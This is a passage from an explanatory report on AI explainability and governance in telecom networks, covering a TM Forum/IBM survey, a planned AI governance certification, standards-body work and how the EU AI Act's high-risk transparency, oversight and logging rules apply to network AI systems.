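TM Forum and IBM's Institute for Business Value surveyed AI decision-makers at 130 operators. Mark Newman's *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success* reports that 72 percent were confident their AI was trustworthy, but only 14 percent of all operators could produce "externally reviewable evidence" of it.

TM Forum's *Trust and assurance*, the report on the survey, describes the sample as 130 "leaders in operators globally", so some companies may have had more than one respondent. Even with a random sample of 130, the 14 percent would have a margin of error of about 6 points. Developing Telecoms quotes TM Forum's chief executive, Nik Willets, as putting the share with "regulator-ready evidence" at 18 percent. The figures could differ because he combined answers to several questions or used a different definition of evidence.

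The gap between 72 and 14 percent is too large to be due to these uncertainties alone. But it doesn't measure explainability, which Newman lists as one of four things operators need, along with observability, traceability and assurance. An operator could have a complete record of a model's actions without being able to explain any of them. Engineers could also get a SHAP chart for every alarm while the operator still lacks evidence that would satisfy an outside auditor.

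Newman reports that the survey showed AI deployment and governance moving roughly in step, although the researchers had expected operators to deploy AI faster than they could govern it. Operators lack proof that their systems follow the rules they have written. He argues that attestations from company auditors won't be enough for autonomous systems, and that operators need software that produces evidence continuously.

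Rakhee Chachra, who leads telecom research at IBM's institute, says regulation is associated with a stronger approach to AI risk. Regulation may be the cause, but large operators in strictly regulated countries may already have had better controls.

### Does the new certification require explanations?

TM Forum uses the survey to justify a certification that it announced with the consultancy Accenture in October 2026. The Trustworthy AI Governance Certification will assess how mature an operator's governance is, how well prepared its staff are and who is accountable for its AI. TeleSemana's *TM Forum y Accenture preparan una certificación de gobernanza de IA* (2026) reports that the certification is still in development and has no release date. Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* describes it as the future result of a multi-year collaboration.

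According to TeleSemana, the certification approach involves documenting who authorises an automated decision, which controls apply, how people supervise the system and what evidence remains when several AI agents interact. An operator could do all of this without explaining any individual decision, so the certification as announced doesn't require such explanations, although the final criteria could.

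In TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*, Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on trustworthy AI, argues that logs may not be enough and that operators have to be able to reconstruct decisions. He says an operator should be able to show, among other things, why a model made a particular decision.

Reconstructing a decision is easier than explaining it. An auditor who has the slicing agent's inputs, the exact model version and a record of any random choices should be able to rerun the agent and get the same division of 36, 3 and 11 blocks. This would confirm that the log is genuine and that nobody changed the action afterwards, but it wouldn't show why the agent chose 36. The auditor could, however, use the stored inputs later to apply SHAP or search for a counterfactual. A certification that required operators to keep those inputs would therefore make explanations possible without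 prescribing a method.

ServiceNow, Amazon Web Services and ten operators support the programme. It uses four headings, which Lupo calls policy, people, process and platform controls. TelecomTV's *What’s up with… TM Forum, Etisalat, telco capex* reports that operators will be able to compare their maturity through validations of "trust levels". A high trust level could reflect good procedures more than good explanations, so a customer or regulator would need to see the evidence behind it.

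At a TM Forum hackathon in Dallas in October 2026, more than 200 developers in 40 teams built ways to govern autonomous agents in a simulated telecom environment. The winning entry, from the technology company Infosys, showed how software could stop operations that exceeded set limits and ask a person for approval. It also recorded events and checked for performance drift. These safeguards work without an explanation, although the person asked for approval might want one.

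### What do the standards bodies specify?

A standard could help operators compare explanations by defining what an explanation is, specifying an interface to deliver it, or setting a metric for its quality. The main telecom standards bodies have worked mostly on definitions, studies and the systems around the model.

*Explicability and transparency of AI processing*, a 2023 report from the European standards body ETSI, describes steps that designers can take to make an AI system's processing explicable, with an emphasis on documentation. Such documentation could help an auditor find out what a system is for and which data it uses, but it doesn't test whether a SHAP chart is faithful.

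ETSI has since taken up other AI topics. TelecomTV's summary of early November 2026 reports a new ETSI specification on harmful deepfakes and a new group on the exchange of meaning in AI-based networks. ETSI and bodies from South Korea and Japan are also discussing whether to create a global partnership for AI standards, which might eventually work on explanations.

3GPP's technical report 28.908, its Release 18 study of AI management, discusses indicators of explainability, fairness and robustness. An operator could in principle use the explainability indicators to tell a supplier how explainable a model must be. The two would first have to agree on how to calculate them, and a technical report doesn't oblige either of them to use them.

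The O-RAN Alliance specifies interfaces that carry the data an explanation would need. An xApp receives measurements from radio nodes and sends back control requests through the E2 interface. The non-real-time RIC sends policies to the near-real-time RIC through the A1 interface. An operator that logged the traffic on both interfaces could show what an xApp received and the control requests it sent, but the logs wouldn't contain the reasons for those requests, which are internal to the xApp.

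Recommendation Y.3172 (2019), from the telecom standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU-T), describes an architecture for machine learning in networks. The architecture includes a sandbox where operators can train and test models before using them in the network. Deletion tests or searches for shortcuts would fit there, but the recommendation does not cover which explanation method to use.

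Under these documents, two suppliers to the same operator could both report each KPI's "contribution" but mean different things. One might mean the share of an alarm score due to that KPI, and the other its statistical association with past faults. The operator would have to write its own definition and tests into its contracts.

### When does the EU AI Act apply to a network?

The EU AI Act's strictest rules on explanations apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The high-risk systems in Annex III include those that providers intend as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. For this category, the Act refers to the EU directive on critical entities, which lists providers of public electronic communications networks. A mobile network can therefore count as critical digital infrastructure, but an AI system that helps run it isn't automatically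 a safety component.

Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory text, describes these safety components as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure, property, or people's health and safety, but that the infrastructure can function without. The table applies this description to some network systems. Its first and last rows follow the recital closely, but the other classifications are interpretations that a regulator or court might not share.

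| System | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-alarm control in a cloud data centre | Yes | The recital gives this example |
| Slicing agent for ordinary traffic | Probably not | It allocates capacity and doesn't directly protect people or equipment |
| Detector that warns of overheating in a base station | Probably | It protects equipment, and the station can run without it |
| Agent that reserves capacity for emergency calls | Unclear | A failure could endanger people, but the agent also provides the service itself |
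| Intrusion detector used only for cybersecurity | No | The recital excludes such systems |

The emergency-call agent is hard to classify because Article 3 of the Act defines safety components more broadly, including those whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A recital helps courts interpret the Act but can't override its articles. An operator that treated every allocation agent as exempt would therefore take a legal risk with agents that serve hospitals, ambulances or industrial robots.

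Under Article 6, a system listed in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider has to document its assessment that the system qualifies. Software that sorts duplicate alarms might qualify, but a detector whose output triggers an emergency shutdown probably would not.

### What Articles 13 and 14 demand

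Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the operator. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

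A vendor that sells a high-risk detector is its provider. An operator that develops such a system for its own network has the duties of both provider and deployer. This matters for companies such as Verizon that write their own rApps, at least if they operate in the EU.

Article 14 deals with human oversight. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
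- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system safely, for example with a stop button.

The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it operates. For fast agents, a procedure that lets an engineer follow the agent's overall behaviour and stop it safely might therefore satisfy Article 14, even if no one approves each action.

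Neither article requires a particular explanation method, such as SHAP or counterfactuals, or sets a minimum for faithfulness or a time limit for delivering an explanation. A vendor might argue that a confidence score and a good manual are enough for engineers to interpret a detector's output. An operator could object that its engineers still can't tell false alarms from real ones. Article 13 supports the operator's demand for usable information, but it doesn't specify how well engineers must perform with it.

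Similarly, the law requires that people be made aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require the provider to show that engineers overrule more wrong outputs when they have an explanation. A warning in the training material would raise awareness, but it might not change anyone's decisions.

Article 86 of the Act gives people the right to have a deployer explain the role of a high-risk system in an individual decision that significantly affects them. However, it excludes the critical-infrastructure systems in Annex III. A customer whose slice lost capacity couldn't use Article 86 to demand an explanation from the operator, although the service agreement might give them other rights.

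The Act separately requires high-risk systems to automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. Deployers generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The slicing agent makes about 345,600 decisions a day, so a log of every decision would contain roughly 63 million entries after six months. The Act doesn't clearly require that much detail. An operator could save storage by logging only alarms and changes of model version, but an auditor could then no longer explain most of the agent's actions.

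### When the duties begin

The EU postponed the high-risk rules through its Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for systems listed in Annex III, including safety components of critical digital infrastructure, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

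The Act also has a transitional rule for high-risk systems already on the market or in use when the duties begin. For private operators, the duties apply to these systems only if their design later changes significantly. An operator that installed a detector in 2026 could therefore keep using it after December 2027 without meeting Articles 13 and 14. Retraining the detector on new data might not count as a significant design change, but replacing it with an agent that acts on its own alarms probably would.
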